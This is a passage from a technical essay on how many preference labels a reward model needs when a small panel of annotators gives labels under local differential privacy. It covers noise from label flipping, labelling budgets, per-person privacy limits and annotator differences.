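Above all, none of the experiments varied the number of annotators. They pooled the labels in each dataset without regard to who gave them. The privacy noise is the same however many people gave the labels, but a reward model trained on labels from 36 people may also learn their particular tastes. None of the experiments measured how well such a model predicts other people's choices.

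## How many labels does a usable reward model need?

A reward model is usable if it predicts people's choices well enough to improve a chatbot's answers. Developers can check this by measuring the model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, and by testing whether the chatbot's answers improve when they use the model's scores to select answers or train the chatbot. They need both checks because a model can be accurate on held-out comparisons without improving the chatbot.

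### How accurate can a reward model be?

People disagree with one another and with themselves, which limits how well any model can predict their preferences. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer 68% of the time, falling to 59% when their first preference was slight. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) gives the agreement between researchers and annotators on Anthropic-HH as 63%. The 50 people Wu recruited online agreed with that dataset's labels 56% of the time.

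Agreement between two people is often taken as the ceiling for a model. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) does this for a pool of 16 experts, who agreed on 71.4% of pairs, and concludes that its model's accuracy of 65.7% closes most of the gap. But a good model can do better than a second expert, because it can always pick the majority's favourite. If every pair split the experts 83–17, two of them would agree about 72% of the time, while a model that picked the favourite would match a random expert 83% of the time. In general, if two people agree on a share a of comparisons, then

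a ≤ highest possible accuracy ≤ ½ + ½√(2a − 1)

The lower limit applies when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and the upper limit applies when all pairs are equally contested. The ceiling for predicting one expert is therefore between 71% and 83%. If researchers and annotators have similar tastes, the ceiling for Anthropic-HH is between 63% and 75%, so it is unsurprising that some models exceed 63%.

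A rater's rate of agreement with the majority, another common measure, can be misleadingly high on small panels. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgements on AI-generated graphics, reports that a single rater matches the majority of a five-person panel 74% of the time. But its formula counts the rater's own vote as part of the majority, so five people flipping coins would score 69%. A developer should compare each rater only with the others.

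To be usable, a reward model trained on a panel's labels also has to beat any reward model the developer could download. *DualEval* (2026) tested a public reward model on comparisons with a clear human winner. The model picked the winner 57% of the time in coding, 60% on general prompts and 71% in mathematics. A proprietary model scored 74%, 74% and 88%.

### Does higher accuracy mean better answers?

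The simplest test of a reward model in use is best-of-N selection. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a judge checks whether the highest-scoring answer is better than a random one.

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark predicts fairly well how useful it is for choosing among answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) scored 113 reward models on a benchmark with one correct answer among four, then used each model to choose among 16 answers on standard tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. The correlation between benchmark score and performance on those tests was 0.87.

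The benchmark score predicts the results of training much less well. When Malik and colleagues tuned a chatbot by PPO with 17 of the reward models, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good chatbots. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the chatbot. An earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among the top models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with chatbot quality.

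*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) investigates why more accurate reward models do not always produce stronger chatbots. According to Malik and colleagues' summary, it found that the spread of a model's scores across answers to the same prompt also matters. This is a particular concern with privatised labels, because uncorrected training on them shrinks the differences between scores. A reward model trained this way could rank answers well and still improve a chatbot only slowly.

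The plateau in the PPO results is encouraging for a small panel, because a moderately accurate reward model may train a chatbot about as well as an excellent one. But the benchmark mostly tests whether answers are correct, safe and on topic, and nobody has shown the same plateau for matters of opinion.

### How much do more labels help?

Evidence from 2022 suggested a minimum of about 2,000 comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human annotators and trained smaller ones, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. Below roughly 2,000 comparisons, models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but making four passes over the same data was no better than making one. The threshold may not be general, as the researchers mention other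 internal results in which it did depend on model size.

More recent work gets useful results from small datasets by relying more on what the model learned in pre-training. *GFRIEND* (2025) trained a reward model on about 3,000 examples from a public set of 80,000. On some benchmarks, this model matched or beat models trained on the full set.

In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) used even less computation by keeping a two-billion-parameter language model fixed and training a small network of under 600,000 weights on its features. They varied the number of labelled pairs from 500 to 10,000 and the share of wrong labels from about 5% to 45%. With few labels or many errors, the small network did at least as well as a fine-tuned language model, and its results varied less between runs. On helpfulness data, the fine-tuned model improved more as labels became more plentiful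 and accurate. A panel of 36 at ε = 1 has a modest number of labels and many errors, so the small network is a sensible starting point. It also trains in about half a minute on an ordinary processor, which makes it easy to compare settings.

A reward model supplied the labels in that study, and most of its errors fell on close pairs. Privatising labels with randomised response also flips clear-cut choices, which are easier to learn from when they are not flipped.

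Beyond the first few thousand labels, returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. For each reward model, they measured the improvement from best-of-N selection at the best value of N. This improvement was linear in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. On this curve, the panel's 36,000 labels, without privacy, achieve 69% of the gain between the smallest and largest datasets. Privacy at ε = 1 reduces them to the equivalent of 7,700 true labels, which achieve 45%.

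The 45% figure may be too pessimistic. Aouad and colleagues used 300 comparisons per prompt and enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, so their smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Randomly flipping labels makes them less informative but doesn't reduce the variety of prompts. With noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones, the same curve still fit, though less closely. The researchers suspect that noisy labels follow the curve only when there are more of them.

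Choosing the comparisons well can reduce the number needed. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, fit a linear model to a language model's fixed features and request human labels in batches of 50. For each unlabelled pair, they compute

remaining uncertainty = margin of error in the predicted reward difference − size of the predicted difference

and ask about the pairs where this is largest. A pair with a wide margin of error gets low priority if its winner is already clear. On Anthropic-HH, this gave higher accuracy than random selection and four other methods, averaged over 50 runs. The method also works with randomised labels, but the developer has to widen the margins of error, by a factor of about 2.2 at ε = 1 for close comparisons.

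### What happens when researchers flip labels at random?

Several studies of annotation errors have deliberately flipped labels, which is the same operation as randomised response. A flip rate of q corresponds to ε = log[(1 − q)/q], so their results also serve as privacy experiments.

Wu trained reward models of two sizes on all 160,800 training pairs of Anthropic-HH after flipping some of the labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced a share of its labels with random ones, which reversed about half of the replaced labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) flipped labels before DPO and compared the resulting model with one trained by DPO on clean labels, so a score of 50% means the two are equally good. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) also used DPO, but compared the tuned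 model with the same model before tuning.

| Study | Labels flipped | Equivalent ε | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | 10% | 2.2 | Reward accuracy falls by 0.9 points |
| Wu (smaller model) | 30% | 0.8 | Reward accuracy still above 61% |
| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | About 12.5% | 1.9 | RewardBench accuracy 80.4%, from 84.3% |
| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | About 25% | 1.1 | RewardBench accuracy 75.7% |
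| *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* | 10% | 2.2 | DPO wins 45.9% against clean-label DPO |
| *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* | 30% | 0.8 | DPO wins 34.5% against clean-label DPO |
| Gao, Alon and Metzler | 45% | 0.2 | DPO still wins more than 50% against the starting model |

Reward models still learn at flip rates near that of ε = 1, but the flips harm the chatbot's answers more than accuracy. In the DPO experiment, accuracy on clean comparisons fell only slightly, while the win rate dropped by 11 points. The paper's own reweighted method had a win rate of 53% to 55% at every flip rate. It beat clean-label training and did best with the most flips, which suggests that part of its advantage does not come from repairing labels.

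Wu found a similar gap between accuracy and score differences. The average score difference between preferred and rejected answers halved at a flip rate of 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Wu interprets this as a loss of signal that doesn't show up in accuracy. Much of the drop probably occurs because uncorrected flips shrink the scale of the scores, which halves small differences at a flip rate of 25% and large ones at lower rates. A change of scale alone would not affect which answer best-of-N selects. But Wu's best-of-N results worsened as flips increased, and the gain disappeared at 50%, so the flips also damaged the ranking.

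Which labels are flipped also matters. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, the signal almost vanished, but reversing the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. Randomised response is much less harmful than reversing the closest pairs, because it leaves most of them correctly labelled.

In experiments by Gao, Alon and Metzler, additional noise did more harm when the noise rate was already high. Below a noise rate of 30%, an extra 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The formula for effective labels explains why, since for close comparisons, going from 30% to 40% flips cuts the information in each label to a quarter, and going from 40% to 45% cuts it to a quarter again. Stronger regularisation generally did not help.

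### How do privacy flips combine with human disagreement?

Gao, Alon and Metzler cite evidence that crowd workers contradict experts on 19% to 37% of comparisons. The 27% flip rate at ε = 1 is near the middle of that range, so privacy at this level adds about as many disagreements as crowd workers produce on their own.

The two rates combine by the disagreement formula that PROPS uses, which gives less than their sum because a flip sometimes turns a contradiction into agreement. If workers contradict experts 25% to 37% of the time, their recorded labels do so 38% to 44% of the time at ε = 1, and 31% to 40% at ε = 2. The panel at ε = 1 is therefore around the point where Gao, Alon and Metzler saw performance fall steeply. Their curve is for training without a correction on a fixed number of labels, but a developer can apply a correction and collect more labels.

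The effective number of labels already accounts for this combination. It converts randomised human labels into an equivalent number of ordinary ones, which also contain disagreement, so discounting for disagreement again would count it twice.

### A labelling budget

No experiment has established how many labels a panel's reward model needs. A reasonable working target is 5,000 effective labels. That is 2.5 times the old threshold of 2,000, more than *GFRIEND* used, and in the middle of the range that Sun and colleagues tested.

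At ε = 1, a randomised label on a close comparison is worth 0.214 true labels. The developer must therefore collect 5,000/0.214, or about 23,400 labels, which is 650 from each of 36 people. At a minute per comparison, that is 11 hours of work each. The table gives the number of labels per person for other values of ε and for easier comparisons:

| ε | All close (50–50) | Half close, half 90–10 | All 90–10 |
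|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,320 | 2,770 | 6,180 |
| 1 | 650 | 770 | 1,560 |
| 2 | 240 | 270 | 420 |
| 4 | 150 | 150 | 170 |

Clear-cut comparisons require more labels because random flips obscure the rare but informative votes for the unpopular answer. At ε = 1, 1,000 labels from each panel member would meet the requirements in the first two columns but not the third. At ε = 0.5, they would not meet any of them.

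A developer may also want to collect pairs that are not near-ties. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on Anthropic-HH, discarded the pairs to which it gave similar scores, and trained new reward models on the rest. The new models produced better chatbots from less data. When GPT-4 relabelled a sample 12 times, it agreed with the original labels less than half the time on the 20% of pairs with the smallest score differences, and 83% of the time on the 20% with the largest.

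Zhao and Jun favour pairs whose winner is uncertain, so the two findings seem to conflict. One explanation is that the closest pairs in a real dataset often have no meaningful difference for a model to learn. The theory of effective labels does not account for this, because it compares true and randomised labels on the same pair and does not measure whether the pair was worth labelling. A panel would probably do best to label pairs of answers that differ in some identifiable way but still divide opinion. It can also apply the filter used by Lin and colleagues to a model trained on randomised labels, with no further loss of privacy.

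### Testing on privatised labels

A developer without true labels can test on randomised ones by inverting the earlier relation between the two accuracies:

corrected accuracy = (observed accuracy − q)/(p − q)

Suppose a reward model matches 58% of 1,000 held-out labels at ε = 1. Its corrected accuracy is (0.58 − 0.269)/0.462, or 67%. The correction also raises the standard error from 1.6 points to 3.4, so the 95% range is about 61% to 74%. This is enough to show that the model has learned something, but the range is too wide to tell whether the model is mediocre or good.

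If the panel of 36 uses 23,400 of its labels for training, it has 12,600 left for testing, which reduces the standard error to about 1 point. These figures treat the labels as independent, although labels from the same person may not be. The observed accuracy should not be much above 73%, the share of labels that randomisation leaves unchanged. If it is, test labels have probably leaked into the training data.

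Comparing two models on the same test labels is more precise than using a separate test set for each, because only the pairs they rank differently affect the measured difference in accuracy. If the models differ on 20% of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of that difference is 3.1 points at ε = 1, compared with 4.8 points for separate test sets of 1,000 pairs each.

The human ceiling is harder to measure. To estimate how often two people agree, the developer needs pairs that two annotators have both labelled. Since both labels are randomised,

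true agreement = ½ + (observed agreement − ½)/(p − q)²

Dividing by (p − q)² magnifies the error much more. At ε = 1, the standard error is 7.4 points with 1,000 pairs that have two labels each. It would fall to about 3 points if the panel arranged its 12,600 test labels as 6,300 such pairs, and the panel could still use those labels to test accuracy.

Annotators can also judge the answers that the reward model selects. The developer shows them the model's best-of-N pick beside a randomly chosen answer, randomises their votes and applies the same correction as for accuracy. If people truly prefer the pick 60% of the time, 1,000 votes at ε = 1 would put the estimate about three standard errors above an even split. An AI judge would be cheaper and need no privacy budget, but it would not measure this panel's preferences.

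## What changes when the guarantee must cover a person rather than one answer?

Under a per-label guarantee at ε = 1, the flips hide any single choice fairly well. But an observer who combines many of one person's labels can still learn a lot about that person.

Suppose people with some trait, such as a political leaning, pick A 60% of the time, and people without it pick A half of the time. An observer sees 500 randomised labels from one person, who is equally likely to have the trait or not. At ε = 1, each label is flipped with probability 0.269, which leaves the 50% share unchanged and reduces the 60% share to 0.269 + 0.462 × 0.6, or 54.6%. The observer expects about 250 recorded As from someone without the trait and 273 from someone with it, with a standard deviation of about 11.2 in both cases. If the observer guesses "trait" whenever the count is above the midpoint, each average lies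 11.5 labels, or 1.03 standard deviations, from that midpoint, and the guess is right 85% of the time.

The same calculation for other numbers of labels gives:

| Labels seen | No flips | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 52% | 51% |
| 100 | 84% | 68% | 60% |
| 500 | 99% | 85% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 93% | 78% |

The per-label guarantee holds throughout, but it covers a change in one answer, whereas the trait changes about 50 of the 500.

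To make this inference, the observer must know which labels came from the same person and how people with the trait tend to answer. A developer who pays annotators by the label probably knows the first, and opinion surveys can supply the second. Jiang and colleagues define their guarantee for a single preference record, but the harm they want to prevent can easily come from several records combined. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of investment advisers who rate a model's recommendations, and whose labels may reveal their strategies and how much risk they accept.

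A per-annotator guarantee treats everything one person contributes as a single record, so the privacy inequality must hold for any two complete sets of answers the person might have given. This directly limits how well an observer can infer the person's traits. *Information Contraction under (ε,δ)-Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Nuradha, George and Hirche, 2026) generalises a known result about total variation distance, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the best possible guess can beat a coin flip. Any ε-private method multiplies that distance by at most p − q. At ε = 1, an observer who starts from even odds can be right at most 73% of the time, whatever the trait and however many questions the person answered.

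### Splitting one budget across many answers

The simplest way to meet the per-annotator guarantee is to divide the budget equally among a person's m labels and randomise each at ε/m. With a total of ε = 1 and 1,000 labels per person, each label gets a budget of 0.001, and the software keeps it with probability 50.025%. On average, 500.25 of an annotator's 1,000 recorded labels are correct and 499.75 are wrong.

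For close comparisons, the effective number of labels from the whole panel is

K × m × [(e^(ε/m) − 1)/(e^(ε/m) + 1)]² ≈ Kε²/(4m) when ε/m is small

Asking for twice as many labels doubles m but cuts the information in each label to a quarter, so the panel's total halves. For K = 36, the effective number is:

| Labels per person | Total ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | 21 | 33 | 36 |
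| 2 | 4.3 | 15 | 42 | 67 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 8.6 | 31 | 84 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 14 | 52 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.58 |

At ε = 1, the panel's 36,000 labels are worth about a hundredth of one true label. The developer would do better to keep one label from each person and discard the other 35,964, which would give the same 8 effective labels as the poll of 36.

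With a larger privacy budget, it becomes worthwhile to collect a few labels per person. The most efficient budget for a single label is about 2.2, so a developer with a total budget of ε per person should ask each person for roughly ε/2.2 labels. The panel then yields about 0.29 × K × ε effective labels. At ε = 8, that means four labels per person and 84 effective labels in total, but the guarantee is weak because it allows an observer's odds to change by a factor of up to about 3,000. Even then, a reward model with five weights would have a typical error of about 12 points, compared with 1.3 points for the full panel under a per-label guarantee at ε = 1.

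When the guarantee covers a person, a few dozen annotators fall far short of the 5,000 effective labels used as the working target for a usable model. Reaching that target at ε = 1 per person takes 23,400 labels, the same number as at ε = 1 per label, but each must come from a different person. At ε = 8 per person, it takes about 2,200 people.

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound with the same pattern for a linear reward model trained with the unbiased loss. With probability at least 1 − α,

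error in the weights ≤ [C/(γ√λ)] × (e^(ε/m) + 1)/(e^(ε/m) − 1) × √[(d + log(1/α))/(Km)]

Here λ is the smallest amount of variation in the comparisons along any direction, and γ and C have the same roles as in Chowdhury and colleagues' bound. This bound extends theirs by replacing ε with ε/m. When m is large, the middle factor is close to 2m/ε. It grows faster than the last factor shrinks, so the whole bound grows in proportion to √m/ε.

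For close comparisons, the error grows with m almost as fast as its upper bound does. Under the effective-label formula, going from one label per person to 1,000 at ε = 1 makes the large-sample error 29 times as large, while the bound grows by a factor of √1,000, or about 32. The bound alone could not prove that the error grows, because the true error could be far below it.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every per-annotator method, including those that rely on a trusted party. It is of order

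d/√(Km) + √d/(√m × Kε)

and it falls as m grows. This is a worst-case result, because it says only that some set of true weights is at least this hard to learn. The gap between the two bounds leaves room for a method that benefits from extra labels, and their own algorithm, which needs a trusted party, is an attempt to find one.

### Does a small chance of failure help?

Splitting the budget is wasteful because the guarantee has to hold even for extremely unlikely outcomes. Suppose an observer wants to know whether an annotator chose A on all 1,000 questions or B on all of them. At a budget of 0.001 per label, each recorded label multiplies or divides the observer's odds by e^0.001. The odds change by the full factor of e only if all 1,000 recorded labels point the same way, which practically never happens. Usually the labels almost cancel, and the observer is right less than 51% of the time,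 although the guarantee allows up to 73%.

The small allowance δ in the privacy definition lets a method disregard such outcomes. Acharya, Liu and Sun (2022), in *Discrete Distribution Estimation under User-level Local Differential Privacy*, state the standard rule, known as advanced composition. If each of m labels has a budget of ε₀, their total budget is

ε₀ × √[2m log(1/δ)] + m × ε₀ × (e^(ε₀) − 1)

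with a failure probability of δ. The budget per label can now shrink as 1/√m instead of 1/m. Each label's information then falls as 1/m, which cancels the growth in the number of labels. Acharya and colleagues find the same contrast when they estimate how often each of several answers occurs. With plain splitting the error grows as √m, and with δ it stays about level.

However, the number of effective labels stays level at a low value. With a total of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the panel gets about 0.36 effective labels whether each person gives 100 labels or 1,000. Exact accounting, which is less pessimistic than the formula, raises this to about 0.65. One label per person gives 7.7 and needs no δ. At ε = 8, exact accounting gives about 25 effective labels from 1,000 labels per person, compared with 84 from four labels per person. A developer who already has thousands of labels per person loses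 less by using δ, but has no reason to collect that many for this purpose.

### How much can one private message reveal?

An annotator's software could analyse all 1,000 answers and send a single randomised message that uses the whole privacy budget, instead of randomising each label separately. The developer would never see the individual answers, and the software could focus the message on the information most useful for training.

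There is a limit to what such a message can carry. The polling argument measured evidence by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average of log-odds. For a message that satisfies ε-local privacy, the divergence between any two sets of answers is at most

ε × tanh(ε/2) = ε × (p − q)

This limit follows from the bounds that Nuradha and colleagues prove, with δ set to zero. Randomised response on a single bit reaches it exactly. The report moves the log-odds by ε in the right direction with probability p and in the wrong direction with probability q, for an average of ε(p − q). At ε = 1 the limit is 0.46 nats (0.67 bits) per person, or 24 bits across 36 people.

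The true limit is lower, because the divergence compares the two most different sets of answers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mutual Information Optimally Local Private Discrete Distribution Estimation*, derive the exact maximum when every possible set of answers is equally likely beforehand. When a person has very many possible sets of answers, their formula gives 0.123 nats at ε = 1, which brings the panel's total to 6.4 bits. At ε = 8, the total is about 256 bits.

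At ε = 1, one randomised yes-or-no answer carries 0.111 nats of information if both choices are equally likely, and the best possible message about 1,000 answers carries only about 11% more. This limit applies to every local method and every panel, not just to a contrived worst case.

With 6.4 bits, a developer could at best identify one of about 84 equally likely possibilities. Recording just the sign of each of 1,000 unpredictable weights takes 1,000 bits. A pre-trained language model may considerably narrow the range of plausible reward models before anyone annotates, but the panel can still add only a few bits.

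How the panel uses those bits still matters, because a well-chosen summary can reflect all 1,000 comparisons, while a single flipped answer reflects only one.

### Can annotators summarise their own labels first?

For a single number, a good summary works remarkably well. Acharya and colleagues describe a method for estimating a coin's bias when each person has seen many flips of the same coin. It also fits the earlier reward model whose only feature is whether an answer cites a source. The developer wants to know how often people choose the answer with the source, and proceeds in two stages:

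1. Half of the annotators find a rough range. Each annotator's software calculates that person's own share of choices for cited answers and marks which of several ranges it falls in. It flips each mark, including the blank ones, with probability 1/(e^(ε/2) + 1). The developer picks the range with the most marks.
2. The developer sends the midpoint of that range to the other annotators. Their software reports, by randomised response at the full ε, whether each person's own share is above the midpoint. The developer then works backwards from the proportion above it to the underlying share.

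The second stage succeeds because a person's 1,000 labels estimate the underlying share with a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the underlying share rises by one point near the midpoint, the chance that a given person's share is above the midpoint rises by about 25 points, while the chance that a single label for the same question favours the cited answer rises by only one point. The flips add the same noise in both cases, but the signal is about 25 times as large in the second stage.

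The resulting squared error is of order 1/(mKε²), so K people with m labels each are as useful as m × K people who each contribute one randomised label at ε, up to a constant factor. In principle, 36 people with 1,000 labels each could replace 36,000 people with one label each, while keeping a per-person guarantee. The theorem requires K to be at least C log(m)/ε², with an unspecified constant C, because with too few people the first stage fails to find the right range.

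For a panel of 36, the outcome depends heavily on ε. Suppose 18 people first vote on which of 20 ranges, each five points wide, contains the true share. Even if all 18 people's shares fall in the correct range, that range wins outright only about half the time at ε = 1, compared with about 98% of the time at ε = 2. When this first stage succeeds at ε = 1, the other 18 people can estimate the share with a standard error of roughly 1 to 3 points, depending on how close the range's midpoint is to the true share. Collecting one randomised label from each of the 36 people instead gives a standard error of 18 points. A developer who already knows the approximate share from public data could skip the first stage and use the whole panel for the second.

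No local method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. A contraction result in *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) shows that an ε-private message carries at most a fraction (p − q)² of the information that a person's labels hold about an unknown quantity. At ε = 1 that is 21%, the same fraction that a close comparison keeps under a per-label guarantee. A per-annotator guarantee therefore limits the panel to at most the 7,700 effective labels it had under the per-label one. The summary method comes close to that limit when estimating a single number.

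The method assumes that everyone's labels come from the same distribution. Acharya and colleagues extend their results to people whose distributions differ, but only if the differences are very small compared with 1/m and 1/K. If annotators' true shares differ by ten points, the 1.6-point precision of each person's own share no longer applies to the population.

The experiments with such methods also used far more than a few dozen people. Acharya and colleagues tested their method on 9,000 simulated users at ε = 0.9, with 32 to 512 samples each. The method's error was at most 2.5 times that of a benchmark in which every sample came from a different user with a separate privacy budget.

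Kent, Berrett and Yu (2024), in *Rate Optimality and Phase Transition for User-Level Local Differential Privacy*, simulated 500 users with 100 to 10,000 samples each. They used a similar two-stage method, except that people in the second stage sent their own averages with added noise. They compared it with splitting the budget and with sending each person's average once without first finding a range. As the samples per person increased, both simpler methods fell further behind the benchmark in which each sample has its own budget. The two-stage method kept pace with the benchmark at ε = 1, 2 and 4, but not at ε = 0.5, because even 500 users were too few for the first stage.

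They then tried the method on records of traffic stops by the Texas State Patrol, where each officer, like an annotator on a panel, contributed many records. They kept 822 officers with 300 stops each and estimated how often a stop led to a search. The two-stage method beat both a single randomised record per officer and a noisy average from each officer when ε was at least 1. When they estimated the racial make-up of the people stopped, using four categories, it beat both only when ε was at least 2. The test is encouraging because real officers presumably differ in how often they search, but the panel in the running example has less than a twentieth as many people.

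### What happens with many weights?

A reward model usually needs far more than one number. Kent and colleagues extend their method to d numbers by dividing the people into d equal groups, each estimating one number. With 36 people and 36 features, each group would have only one person, which is too few for even the first stage. Their theorem therefore requires K × min(ε, ε²) to exceed a constant times d log(ed), where e is the base of natural logarithms.

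They also consider annotators with unlimited data. Each annotator would then know the correct weights exactly, but would still have to randomise the message that reports them. Kent and colleagues show that with a fixed number of people, the error in general cannot fall to zero, however many labels each person gives. The proof uses the limit on how much information private messages can carry. If there are more clearly different candidates for the weights than the developer can distinguish from the messages, the developer will sometimes choose a wrong one.

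This matters more as the number of weights grows. For a single number between −1 and 1, the squared error is provably at least of order e^(−12Kε²). With K = 36 people and ε = 1, that is e^(−432), which is effectively zero. For d numbers, the lower bound is of order e^(−CKε²/d) when ε is at most 1 and K is large enough compared with d. As d approaches K, the exponent becomes small and the bound rises towards the largest possible error.

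Their general inequality also covers cases where d is much larger than K. One example is a reward model with 1,000 weights, whose weight vector can point in any direction and has a length of at most 1. For 36 people at ε = 1, the inequality implies a typical error of at least 0.11, no matter how many labels they give. Replacing its loose information constant with the exact limit from Wang and colleagues raises this minimum to about 0.3. Setting every weight to zero, which requires no labels, gives an error of at most 1.

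These lower bounds on error are also worst-case. If the pre-trained model already gives a rough estimate of the weights, the remaining error can be much smaller. But local privacy also increases error outside the worst case. *The Right Complexity Measure in Locally Private Estimation* (2018) proves "localized" lower bounds, which apply near the particular problem being solved instead of only at the hardest problem in a broad class.

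A small δ does not remove the floor either. It was previously unclear whether δ had to be small relative to the number of people or to the total number of samples. If only the total mattered, a developer might have avoided the floor by collecting enough labels per person. Kent and colleagues prove that the same limits hold, up to constants, when δ is below the order of ε/(K log K), where K is the number of people. For the panel at ε = 1, that is about 0.008, far more than a developer would normally accept as a failure probability.

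When there are many features, the most favourable case is one where only a few matter. With enough labels, each annotator's software can identify those features and report only on them. Kent and colleagues show that the number of people required then grows with s × log d, where s is the number of features that matter, rather than with d. When each person has only one sample, such problems are infeasible once d is large compared with Kε². This is an unusual case in which many labels from the same person are better than the same number from different people, even though the labels share one budget.

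This result offers some guidance for a panel of 36, but little assurance that the panel is large enough. One of the theorems for this case, which assumes unlimited data per person, requires K × min(ε, ε²) to exceed 120 × s × log(6d), where K is the number of people and s is the number of relevant features out of d. With one relevant feature out of 1,000 at ε = 1, that means more than 1,000 people. The constant comes from the proof and is probably much larger than necessary, but nobody has shown that 36 people would be enough.

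### Choosing among ready-made reward models

A developer could ask less of the panel by preparing k candidate reward models and using the annotators only to choose the best. Without local privacy, the number of labels this takes grows only as log k, because the developer can reuse the same labels to compare every pair of candidates.

Local privacy prevents that reuse. Gopi, Kamath and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Private Hypothesis Selection*, prove that when each person contributes one sample and ε is below 1, the number of people must be at least of order

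k/(α²ε²)

Here α is the smallest total variation distance between the distributions that any two candidates predict for one sample. Doubling the number of candidates, k, doubles the number of people needed, whereas without local privacy it adds only a fixed number. This holds even if the developer adapts each question to earlier replies. A developer who must fix all the questions in advance needs more people by a factor of log k, according to *Sample-Optimal Locally Private Hypothesis Selection and the Provable Benefits of Interactivity* (2023).

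Both lower bounds are worst-case. Gopi and colleagues base theirs on a problem with many features, only one of which matters, where a single sample reveals little about which one. An annotator's 1,000 labels can reveal much more. Suppose two candidate models rank 200 of the 1,000 pairs differently, and the annotator sides with the better model on 60% of those pairs. Taken together, the annotator's labels favour the better model more than 99% of the time, before any privacy noise is added.

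If each annotator can identify the best candidate alone, the panel only has to hold a private vote. Kent and colleagues analyse such a vote, in which every person marks one candidate and the software flips each mark as in the first stage of the two-stage method. They bound the chance of a wrong winner by

k × e^(−K × min(ε, ε²)/20)

so the number of people needed grows with log k after all. For 36 people at ε = 1 this bound is too loose to be useful, as it exceeds 1 once there are seven candidates. A direct calculation is more favourable. If all 36 people favour the same candidate, it wins outright about 88% of the time against nine rivals and about 63% of the time against 99. If the annotators disagree about which candidate is best, the vote becomes less reliable.

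## What does a small panel of annotators cost, apart from the privacy noise?

A thousand labels from one person provide less information about what people in general prefer than one label from each of a thousand people. The label-counting formulas don't account for this because they treat annotators as interchangeable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the standard preference model also assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism. With only 36 annotators, the differences between them can cause more error than the label flips added for privacy.

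### How many people label preference data?

Small panels have produced training data for influential models. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that about 40 contractors produced the data for InstructGPT. Anthropic recruited more widely, but according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of its data at an early stage.

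Some public datasets now draw on far more people, such as *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which had more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. But small panels are still common when a task needs local or expert knowledge. In *LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), 18 participants in Montreal compared AI-generated images of public spaces. They made 42,235 raw comparisons, or about 2,300 each, which makes theirs the closest real panel to the running example. The researchers used the cleaned data to tune an image generator with DPO. In later tests, participants preferred the tuned model in about 700 comparisons and the original in 300, and were neutral in about 1,100.

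Experts usually give fewer labels because their time is expensive. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), six clinicians earned $300 an hour judging answers to 100 patient questions. For *Eeyore* (2025), a chatbot that simulates patients with depression, ten mental health professionals gave 317 preferences, and the researchers trained on 250 of them.

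### Do reward models learn their annotators' habits?

The InstructGPT researchers split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by people in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by people outside them. Models trained on about 32 people were therefore 2.8 points less accurate on new people. For comparison, PrivDPO at ε = 1 lost an average of 1.2 points on much larger datasets. The 2.8 points may understate the gap for the general public, because OpenAI had screened all of these labelers with the same test.

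Annotators can differ in how much they reward length. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three people rated emoji summaries of sentences on a five-point scale. One rater gave 0.33 points more for each extra emoji, another gave 0.09 more, and the third showed no clear effect. A reward model trained mostly on the first rater's judgements would learn to favour length. It might also exaggerate that preference, since *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that stylistic features such as verbosity predicted reward models' preferences much more strongly than people's.

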